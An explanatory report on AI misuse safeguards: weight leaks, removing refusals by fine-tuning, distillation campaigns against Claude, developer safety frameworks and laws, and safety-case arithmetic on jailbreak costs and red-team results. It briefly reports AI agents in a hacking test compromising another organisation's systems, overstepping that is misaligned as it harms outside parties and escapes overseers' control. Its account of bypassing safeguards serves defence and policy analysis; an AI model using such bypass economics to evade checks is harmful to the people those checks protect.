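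Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has offered qualifying security professionals three levels of access to models including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocking classifiers. Levels limit the damage from a stolen account, provided the operator gives each customer only the level their work requires. If Anthropic detects signs of resale, or of use from a country it doesn't serve, it can require users to verify their identity again, and it bans accounts that fail.

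### When someone else has the weights

Requests from a stolen account still go to the operator's servers, but someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without those servers or any of the operator's gates.

Three early leaks show how little a developer can do once a model's weights are out. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-written stories and anime-style pictures, three days after it launched its image generator. The weights soon spread through file-sharing networks, and hobbyists ran them at home and blended them into new models. NovelAI could secure its repositories, but it had no way to recover the files.

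Meta gave its LLaMA models only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week after the announcement in February 2023, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but within days a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that Miqu was a compressed copy of one of Mistral's older models and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral didn't force the copy's removal, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

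These models were too weak for the leaks to do much harm by today's standards. In at least one of the three cases, and probably two, the files came from someone the developer or its customer had trusted, so keeping outsiders off the servers would not have prevented the leak.

#### How well developers protect weights now

No public report has confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights, although a government that had stolen them would have good reason to keep quiet. Running such a model takes a cluster of expensive chips, so most individual criminals could not afford to run a stolen copy. But a thief could sell the weights to a better-equipped buyer or publish them.

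The usual measure of a developer's security is a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues developed for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 2 can stop professional hackers who aren't especially interested in it. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are for attacks by the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' top-priority operations.

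On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, said this was well below what they would need against China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

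The complaint about the exact rating is reasonable, but Anthropic's own account is similar. In its August risk report, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections. It added that no frontier developer meets the standard it would like to see.

Developers' public claims about security have been hard to check for some time. In 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the security claims four companies made after acknowledging that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. Google DeepMind claimed only level 2 security, which the post called believable but inadequate. xAI claimed to be secure against a motivated non-state attacker, which the post called very implausible. Anthropic claimed protection against organised criminals, but its standard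 excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. The post objected that many outsiders can hack an insider, so a developer vulnerable to many of its own staff is also vulnerable to many other people.

It also argues that a state could steal the weights and then lose control of them by selling them, publishing them or storing them carelessly. A developer that has reached level 3 may therefore have stopped criminals from stealing the model directly, but they could still eventually get it through a state.

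Recent break-ins suggest that the danger doesn't come only from states. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. In September 2026, a small Indian security firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Neither intruder is known to have reached any weights, which a company would normally guard more closely than its messages. But the Hacktron case suggests that weights become harder to protect as hacking ability improves, so a developer could meet the same security standard every year and still become more vulnerable to theft.

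#### DeepSeek R1 with and without its filter

Publishing a model's weights lets people run it without the product layer's limits, just as stealing them does. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 as both an app and a free download, so people could distinguish the app's limits from the model's own. These limits censored political content, but they used the same methods as safety measures.

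In DeepSeek's app, R1 would sometimes start to answer a question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Then an output filter would replace the text with a message that the subject was beyond its scope. When other companies hosted the weights, or people ran them on their own machines, there was no such filter. But R1 still often refused these questions or recited the Chinese government's position, because its training had built those responses into the weights.

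The American search company Perplexity then fine-tuned R1 to remove the refusals. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, gathered some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer factually. In February 2025 Perplexity published the result as R1 1776 and reported that it was about as good at reasoning and mathematics as the original.

The filter was gone on the first day without anyone having to remove it. The refusals lasted until one company put some work into removing them, within a month of the release.

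### Training a copy on the model's answers

Distillation takes a model's abilities without touching its weights. The copier sends the original a large number of questions, records the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. In the simplest version, training minimises

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of the n questions, yᵢ is the original's answer to it, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the copy, with weights θ, assigns to that answer. The loss L falls as the copy becomes more likely to answer as the original did.

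Almost none of the original model's safeguards carry over to a copy trained on its outputs. Account rules and classifiers are separate programs, so the copy never receives them. It could learn refusals from examples, but the copier chooses the questions, most of which are ordinary coding or reasoning problems, and can delete any refusals before training. The copy therefore learns to solve problems without learning when to decline. A conscientious copier can add its own refusals and filters, but the original developer has no control over whether that happens.

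Developers have long used distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill other developers' models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing distillation traffic with other customers' requests and replacing accounts as Anthropic banned them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

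By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and was reporting much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

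The figures add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts. Totals for the other two companies are harder to determine because SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect what customers wrote.

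Anthropic competes with these companies and has used the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Outsiders also can't inspect the account data behind its accusations. But *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a similar warning in September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies described campaigns by six Chinese companies against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own evidence, so the warning isn't a fully independent check.

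#### What a gate can keep out of the copy

A model trained to copy another learns only from the outputs it is trained on. Lee and colleagues trained a fresh model to imitate one that had kept its Korean ability but no longer displayed it, and the fresh model did not acquire the ability. By the same logic, a classifier that stops Claude from writing attack code also stops anyone copying Claude from collecting examples of it. This is probably why Zhipu abandoned Fable. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use, so whatever Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro learned from Claude presumably came from weaker models.

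But blocking one subject doesn't stop the copied model from improving at it indirectly. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning ability carries over. It hasn't published figures for this. The claim is easier to believe for hacking than for biology, where a copy would still need specific facts. If the claim is right, a cybersecurity classifier can keep attack code out of the training set while letting through millions of debugging sessions that improve the copy's hacking ability.

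Anthropic therefore also looks for distillation itself. A single request for a careful data analysis looks harmless, and the copying becomes apparent only when coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. The company now has Claude show users a summary of its internal reasoning, because the full version is more valuable for training. These measures make copying harder, but even rare failures can do serious damage. One company tried over twelve thousand ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and although almost all of them failed, it used those that worked in a larger campaign.

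The developer also cannot undo a successful copying campaign. It can ban the accounts, but it cannot control the transcripts or the model trained on them. If the copier publishes that model's weights, anyone can use the copied abilities without dealing with either company. The table shows what remains of each layer after each route.

| Route | Interface and account rules | System prompt | Classifiers | Refusal training | Filtered training data |
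|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another surface for the same model | Only those set up there | Often replaced by the customer's own | Only if switched on there | Remains | Remains |
| An older model | Usually remain | Depends on the product | Only if the operator has added them | The older model's own | The older model's own |
| A stolen or resold account | Usage caps remain, identity checks fail | Depends on the product | Remain, at the level the account holder was given | Remains | Remains |
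| Leaked, stolen or published weights | Gone | Gone | Gone | Remains until someone retrains the model | Largely remains |
| A distilled copy | Gone | Gone | Gone, though they may have kept some answers out of the copy | Gone unless the copier includes it | The original can't teach what it never learned, but the copier can add it |

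## What company frameworks and laws require

Few rules for AI developers specify which layer a limit belongs in. Most require a result, such as keeping a model from making a terrorist attack significantly more likely, and let the developer choose how to achieve it. A promise by Anthropic about one kind of danger is the clearest exception in the companies' own frameworks.

### Anthropic's promise of classifiers

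Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. For each of four capability levels, it sets out what Anthropic intends to do and what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

A model reaches Anthropic's lowest biological and chemical risk level if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. At that level, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, along with exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties and security controls. These commitments explicitly cover the product layer. Anthropic may change the details only if the new measures are at least as strong.

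Anthropic's recommendation to the industry specifies an outcome instead. A developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use its products or steal its weights. For models that could help design new weapons, the argument must also cover well-funded teams. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about level 4 on RAND's scale. Outside reviewers recently rated Anthropic's own security below that level.

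The table has no row for cybersecurity, so no threshold in this policy required the hacking classifiers Anthropic built for Fable 5. Those classifiers were at issue in June's export-control directive.

In May 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak seemed more likely to cause than a theft. This reasoning shows why Anthropic relies so heavily on classifiers for biology. The argument is less convincing if a thief publishes the weights, because then anyone can have an unguarded model.

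Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. It now says it can't follow its industry recommendations unilaterally, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research. The rewrite also dropped fixed lists of controls for future models, which Anthropic had found too rigid.

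The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safety argument is good enough. If it depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

For a capability found after release, the policy mainly provides for reporting. Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months. It promises an extra analysis when it releases a much more capable model or finds a significantly riskier one in internal use, but neither case covers a new discovery about a model already released. The company can act sooner. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy includes non-binding plans from 2024 for responding to new jailbreaks. Engineers would retrain the classifiers, and could adjust the model's prompt if retraining had to wait.

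### OpenAI's framework and the Astra decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before release, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

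OpenAI does not specify the layer at which a team must reduce risk, and says that doing so "generally does not require reducing capability". It lists three arguments a team might make about malicious users: that the model refuses their requests and resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. The last two rely on the product layer.

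OpenAI presents the evidence in two reports. The first covers the model's capabilities. For it, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. The second lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

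OpenAI measures how much a model helps with known biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids one problem with Anthropic's jailbreak scale, on which several companies with the same weakness could each score theirs at zero. But OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI may weaken its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It would have to announce the change, stay more protective than that competitor, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

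OpenAI's framework deals fairly well with problems discovered after release. OpenAI treats the result of any test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities, and promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. A significant change in how it offers a model, such as publishing the weights or allowing fine-tuning, can also require a new assessment.

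The 2025 text of OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of Critical models until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its model Astra was Critical. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, using thresholds that match the 2025 text, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

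OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a hacking test compromised another organisation's systems. Smaller-scale work continued, but OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under new security requirements.

The September announcement also requires safeguards for such a model to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new attacks on well-defended systems, and to contain the model rapidly if it acts without authorisation. These are sensible aims, but the announcement sets no threshold for meeting either. The company's own instruction was to halt until standards existed, and it interpreted that instruction generously by pausing only partially and then setting broad aims.

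OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this, and described full safety cases (evidence-based arguments of the kind used in aviation) as an aspiration.

### Google DeepMind, and the three side by side

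The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a "safety case" before the general release of a model that reaches a "critical capability level" for misuse. Its examples of safeguards include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, user verification and jailbreak patching. Most of these are at the product layer, but the framework doesn't require any particular one.

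| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four capability levels, none for cybersecurity | High or Critical capability in three fields | A critical capability level, including in cybersecurity |
| Evidence | Risk report with reasoned arguments | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Safety case |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also board and trust | Company leadership, on its advisory group's recommendation | A corporate governance body |
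| Capability found after release | Next periodic report, or earlier action if the company chooses | New review if safeguards appear to be failing or deployment changes significantly | Updated safety case and, if necessary, safeguards |

All three companies decide for themselves whether they have met their standards. Outside testers can supply evidence, but none of the frameworks lets them veto a release.

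### Europe's code and California's law

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority that power. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers them a recognised way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined.

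That chapter gives examples of safety measures at almost every layer. A developer can filter its training data, fine-tune the model to refuse, screen requests and answers, or begin with a small group of vetted users and keep the weights private for a time. It can also give other companies tools for reducing the risks. A signatory need not use all of these measures, but it must show that, given how it releases the model, the ones it chooses are appropriate and can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and malicious fine-tuning.

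How a model is released therefore affects how much each measure counts. An output classifier could provide much of the argument that a hosted model is safe, but very little of the argument for a model with published weights. For the latter, the developer would need filtered training data, training that survives serious attempts to undo it, or evidence that the model isn't dangerous even without safeguards.

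The code also requires a signatory to update the report it gave to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to believe that its safety argument no longer holds. If the risk has become unacceptable, the signatory can add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and tell a company to add mitigations or take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

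California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and judge whether those mitigations are adequate. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't require mitigations at any particular layer, but a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

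This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep it vague. Anthropic says in a footnote that it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents, so its promise about classifiers may have legal force in California only if those documents repeat it.

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 affects mitigations mainly through its request that companies give officials early access to new models. Officials would then have time to test the safeguards, but the order doesn't specify which safeguards developers should build.

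### Laws on sexualised deepfakes

The Grok images gave legislators a more specific problem, and their responses fall on different people.

Britain acted mainly against users. In February 2026 it brought into force an offence of creating, or asking someone to create, an intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if the image is never shared. In January the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue people who make or share such images. Neither measure regulates how AI companies build their products. They may deter someone who makes such images of a colleague under their own name, but are less useful against an anonymous user in another country.

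The US Take It Down Act of 2025 also punishes people who publish such images. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This safeguard applies only after an image is published, and it depends on the victim finding the image.

Other measures target the tool. In January, British ministers said they would use the Crime and Policing Bill to outlaw the supply of nudification apps. A similar EU ban took effect this month. A ban is easy to apply to an app that does nothing else, but harder to apply to a general image editor that can make a fake nude of a stranger and also has thousands of harmless uses.

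In March, the European Parliament adopted a position that exempts systems with effective measures to stop users making such images. This would ban specialised apps and require safeguards in general ones. The operator could use a classifier, retrain the model or remove photo editing altogether, as long as the result was effective. X's January paywall would not have qualified for the exemption.

### A framework for models anyone can download

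Most of these rules assume that the developer still controls the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) address the case where it doesn't. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI (Zhipu), which publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the rules.

The basic principle for releasing model weights is that protections must be in place before release or keep working afterwards. A developer should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it through fine-tuning, since less capable attackers can then download the fine-tuned version. A capability that is acceptable behind an API can therefore be too dangerous to publish.

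The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored" copies. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, perhaps by giving researchers access first or offering only an API while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't retrieve it, and others have to strengthen their defences or limit what hosting sites distribute.

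Tse and colleagues consider filtering the training data one of the most durable safeguards. They would still ship a guard model (a classifier that downloaders can run alongside the main model) because it prevents accidents and helps honest companies, even though an attacker can switch it off. They also consider it necessary to test the model before release by tampering with its weights.

The framework is less definite about where the zones begin. It recommends that developers weigh the model's abilities, its likely attackers and where people will use it against society's capacity to absorb the harm. Because this is a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each factor, two developers could easily disagree about which zone a model belongs in. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in the same month, has hacking ability close to that of Anthropic's Mythos 5. It would be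 hard to place in the green zone unless one believes that defenders gain at least as much from it as attackers.

Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more users got access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave Z.AI several chances to stop the release. Once the weights were public, the earlier limits on access no longer protected anyone, so the case for publishing depended on what the evaluations had found.

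Responsibility for a model can also pass to a company that modifies it. According to the framework, EU rules treat that company as the model's new provider if the changes significantly affect the model's capabilities or systemic risk. This could cover a business that retrains an open model for hacking, but it would be much harder to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist.

### When the wrong happens during training

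All these frameworks assess a model by what might happen once people use it. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this assessment comes too late for copyright. They reject the assumption that a model that no longer produces protected material is legally equivalent to one that never learned from it.

To make the argument as hard for themselves as possible, they grant that a filter or unlearning works perfectly:

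P*(y | x) = P(y | x; retrained model)

Here P* is the probability that the repaired system gives answer y to request x. The equation means that, for every request, the system's answers are statistically identical to those of a model retrained without the protected works.

Even then, they argue, the developer remains liable for infringing copyright when it copied the works onto its servers and again when it trained on them. They compare this to a thief who returns stolen property and may get a lighter punishment, but has still committed theft. They add that the weights may themselves be an unlawful copy, because they are a stable file from which someone with the right tools might recover the text. A filter that hides the text from ordinary users doesn't change the file. Breaking a website's terms or a dataset's licence can similarly create a separate liability.

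The argument assumes that training without permission is infringement, and courts haven't consistently accepted that. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Courts have also disagreed about whether a model's weights can count as a copy of the training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image model wasn't an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on, while a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. Where the copying was unlawful, the argument's central point is persuasive, because a filter added later may limit the damages but can't make the original copying lawful.

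The same reasoning applies to other wrongs a developer commits while collecting data or training. Restricting the model's outputs wouldn't excuse a developer for unlawfully storing images of child abuse or collecting people's medical records without permission.

It doesn't apply to most of the dangers in the company frameworks. Training a model on a lawfully obtained virology paper doesn't injure anyone; the harm comes if somebody uses the model to build a weapon. A perfect filter like the one Utsunomiya and colleagues imagine would prevent that harm as long as every user had to go through it. It would also have protected the women whose photographs Grok altered, because the new images caused the injury. For these harms, the objection to a filter is that it may fail or that someone may get around it, and that has to be judged from evidence about the particular system.

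The point about the weights applies more widely, because a filter leaves dangerous knowledge in them just as it leaves a memorised novel.

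## How to decide which layer is required

Most of these rules let the developer choose the layer, so a company that discovers a dangerous capability in its model has to judge for itself whether gating it at the product layer is enough. Seven questions cover most of what the company needs to know.

1. How much harm can one successful bypass do, and can anyone undo it?
2. What do attackers want, and what can they spend, compared with the cost of a bypass?
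3. How much does the model add to the other tools they could use?
4. Who holds the weights?
5. Can the operator find and repair a bypass before the harm happens?
6. What would legitimate users lose?
7. Does a deeper fix exist, and would it be ready in time?

A developer can't average the answers, because one bad answer may cancel several good ones. For example, it doesn't matter how quickly a company can repair its classifiers once the weights are public.

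### How many failures are tolerable

How often a gate can be allowed to fail depends on the size of the harm. If a gate lets through one attempt in 10,000 and people make 10,000 attempts, one gets through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. An operator can apologise for an insulting reply, like the ones from Bing's chatbot, and carry on, but once someone has a workable design for a pathogen, stopping the next person does little to help. A developer can therefore judge a gate against small harms by its average failure rate. For a catastrophic harm, the developer has to estimate the chance that the gate will fail even once while the model is in service.

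Some small harms are also impossible to undo. A bank can often refund a fraudulent payment, but a website that deletes a faked nude can't delete the copies other people saved. The harm from Grok's images was far below the thousands of deaths at which OpenAI's framework begins to count harm as severe, yet the women in them had no way to get the pictures back. The usual defence of gates is that the operator will learn from each failure and fix it. That defence is weaker when the harm is permanent, because the fix protects only later victims.

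### When a bypass pays

Many attackers want money, and they will stop if an attack costs more than it earns. For them, a bypass pays if

n × v × q > C

Here n is the number of times the attacker can use the bypass before the operator fixes it, v is the value of each use, q is the chance of escaping detection, and C is the cost of finding the bypass.

In the example below, the attack values are invented, but the bypass costs come from FAR.AI's tests, which put a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those tests covered weapons and hacking, so the figures here only represent one gate that is cheap to bypass and one that is expensive to bypass. One attacker sells forbidden images for $1 each and can make 500 before the bypass is fixed. Another wants help with a single theft worth $100,000.

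| Attack | Value if undetected | Cost of bypass | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 images | $500 | $14,000 | Never |
| 500 images | $500 | $58 | If the chance of escaping detection is above 11.6% |
| One theft | $100,000 | $14,000 | If the chance of escaping detection is above 14% |
| One theft | $100,000 | $58 | If the chance of escaping detection is above 0.06% |

The expensive gate stops the image seller without any detection, but it stops the thief only if the operator detects more than 86% of attempts in time to prevent the theft. So the same gate can be adequate for one of a model's abilities and inadequate for another.

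The operator can also make a bypass unprofitable by closing the gap quickly. If the seller makes 50 images a day, 500 images take ten days. If the operator closes the gap after one day, the seller has made only $50, which doesn't cover even the $58 bypass.

Reselling access can make a bypass worth the attacker's search for it. Fifty customers who each want 500 images would together pay $25,000, enough to justify the $14,000 search. The group that Microsoft sued over stolen accounts resold access in this way, at several price levels. An operator should therefore count every potential use of a bypass, including uses by people who could never have found it themselves.

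The cost of a bypass is also hard to estimate. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, left out attacks that revise themselves in response to the model's answers. Such attacks cost more to run but can work better against the strongest safeguards, so an attacker might bypass those on Fable for less, or for much more, than another 14,000-dollar search of the same kind would suggest. If several models can do the task, the relevant C is the lowest cost of bypassing any of them.

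### Attackers who don't want money

The formula fails for someone who wants to kill a large number of people. That person isn't selling anything, so v has no price, and a single use may be enough, so n hardly matters. The chance of being caught afterwards may not deter someone who expects to die. What matters is whether the attacker can afford the bypass:

C ≤ B

where B is the attacker's budget in money, time and skill.

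*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers a "lone wolf" with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Someone near the top of that range could pay $14,000 for a bypass and still have more than half the money left. The gate that ruined the image seller's business might therefore only delay this attacker, although a novice may lack the skill to search for a bypass. A government's intelligence agency could easily afford one.

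Testers can measure a gate with such attackers in mind. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) argues against reporting only the share of attacks that succeed, because that figure ignores the effort behind them. It proposes giving a simulated attacker a fixed budget of strategies and turns per strategy, and recording when the first success comes. The results form a curve showing how likely an attacker is to have succeeded by each point in the budget. A developer worried about profit-driven attackers would look at the average effort needed to succeed, while one worried about mass murder would look at the far end of the curve, where the most persistent attackers are.

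### Turning red-team results into an estimate of risk

A safety case sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough. Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds for misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or it can accept that the model has the ability and use the results of determined attacks to argue that the safeguards hold.

Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the second kind for a hosted model. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to some disaster. Paid testers try to get answers from the model with its safeguards on, and the developer records how long each tester takes to get one request answered, two answered, and so on. An answer earns partial credit if it is less helpful than the unguarded model's. The developer adds the delay that a ban would have caused instead of actually banning testers' accounts, which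 would waste their time. It measures that delay with a separate team that tries to open new accounts despite identity checks.

The result is an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker would lose in getting r requests past the safeguards. The developer uses it to adjust the attacker's chance of success:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests the attacker would make per day, so r/Q is the time that r requests would take without safeguards. The equation means that the attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer. The yearly risk is then

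R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how attackers differ in the time they are willing to spend. The developer calculates R for the guarded model and subtracts the R that would exist without the model. What remains is the model's uplift, expressed as harm per year.

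In this invented example, an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the project would take 20 days with an unguarded model. The red team's results suggest that getting past the safeguards would add 60 days, for a total of 80. Without the model, the project would take 200 days. Of every 100 people who try, 50 would persist for 20 days, ten for 80 days and two for 200 days. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone who persists long enough succeeds.

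| Situation | Days needed | Successes per 100 attempts | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 200 | 2 | |
| Model with safeguards | 80 | 10 | 8 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 50 | 48 |

The safeguards prevent 40 of the 48 successes that the model would otherwise add per 100 attempts, leaving 8. The developer multiplies this 8% by the number of attempts per year and the damage from each success, then compares the result with the highest risk it is willing to accept.

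The weak point in this calculation is the estimate of attackers' patience. If 30 in every 100 would persist for 80 days, the guarded model adds 28 successes instead of eight, even though the red team's results are the same. Nobody has good data on how long would-be terrorists keep trying. Shah and colleagues accept that testers can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach but can't yet reliably say what that means for overall risk. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and warn that choosing every input pessimistically could "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly. The calculation is still useful because the developer has to write down its guess about patience, which critics can then challenge.

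#### How long the operator has to react

The estimate holds only until someone finds a better way past the safeguards. In the example, the developer therefore keeps testing after launch, pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough that a novice might buy them. It also promises that if it learns the risk is rising towards the limit, it will bring the risk back down within a month by repairing the safeguards or restricting the model.

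A month is an arbitrary choice, but Clymer and colleagues test it by simulating a sudden collapse of the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need a long time to complete a weapon, so the developer would have about two months to spare. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 would have met a one-month deadline, since the model was back on sale 19 days after the government's order.

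Some attacks are much faster. A repair the following week would not have stopped the hackers who took over a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that arrive quickly or need only a few requests, and they leave that problem open. For such harms, the operator can't count on future repairs when judging whether the gate is adequate. The gate has to stop the attack while it is happening, or the operator has to withhold the capability from the public.

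### Testing with the gate and without it

The calculation requires both the risk from the model without safeguards and the time that safeguards add, so a developer has to test the model with and without them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) sets out what each combination of results would justify.

| | Safeguards resist dangerous requests | Safeguards often fail |
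|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found without safeguards | Hosting the model or publishing its weights is probably safe | Release may still be safe, but later models will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found without safeguards | Hosting may be safe with restrictions; publishing the weights is not | No release until the safeguards are stronger |

A developer that tested only the finished product couldn't tell which row it was in, and the difference between rows becomes critical if someone steals the weights. Testing only the unguarded model would identify the row but not the column, so the developer couldn't tell whether a hosted version was safe.

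*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, illustrates this with models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged on knowledge alone, the two models would have fallen in the same category. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with questions harmless enough to avoid the safety filters, and they chose their risk thresholds only for illustration.

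Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so there is no earlier copy without refusals to test. They have to train a "helpful-only" version separately. If the model's weights will be public, testing that version is not enough, because an attacker could also train the model to be better at causing harm, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss.

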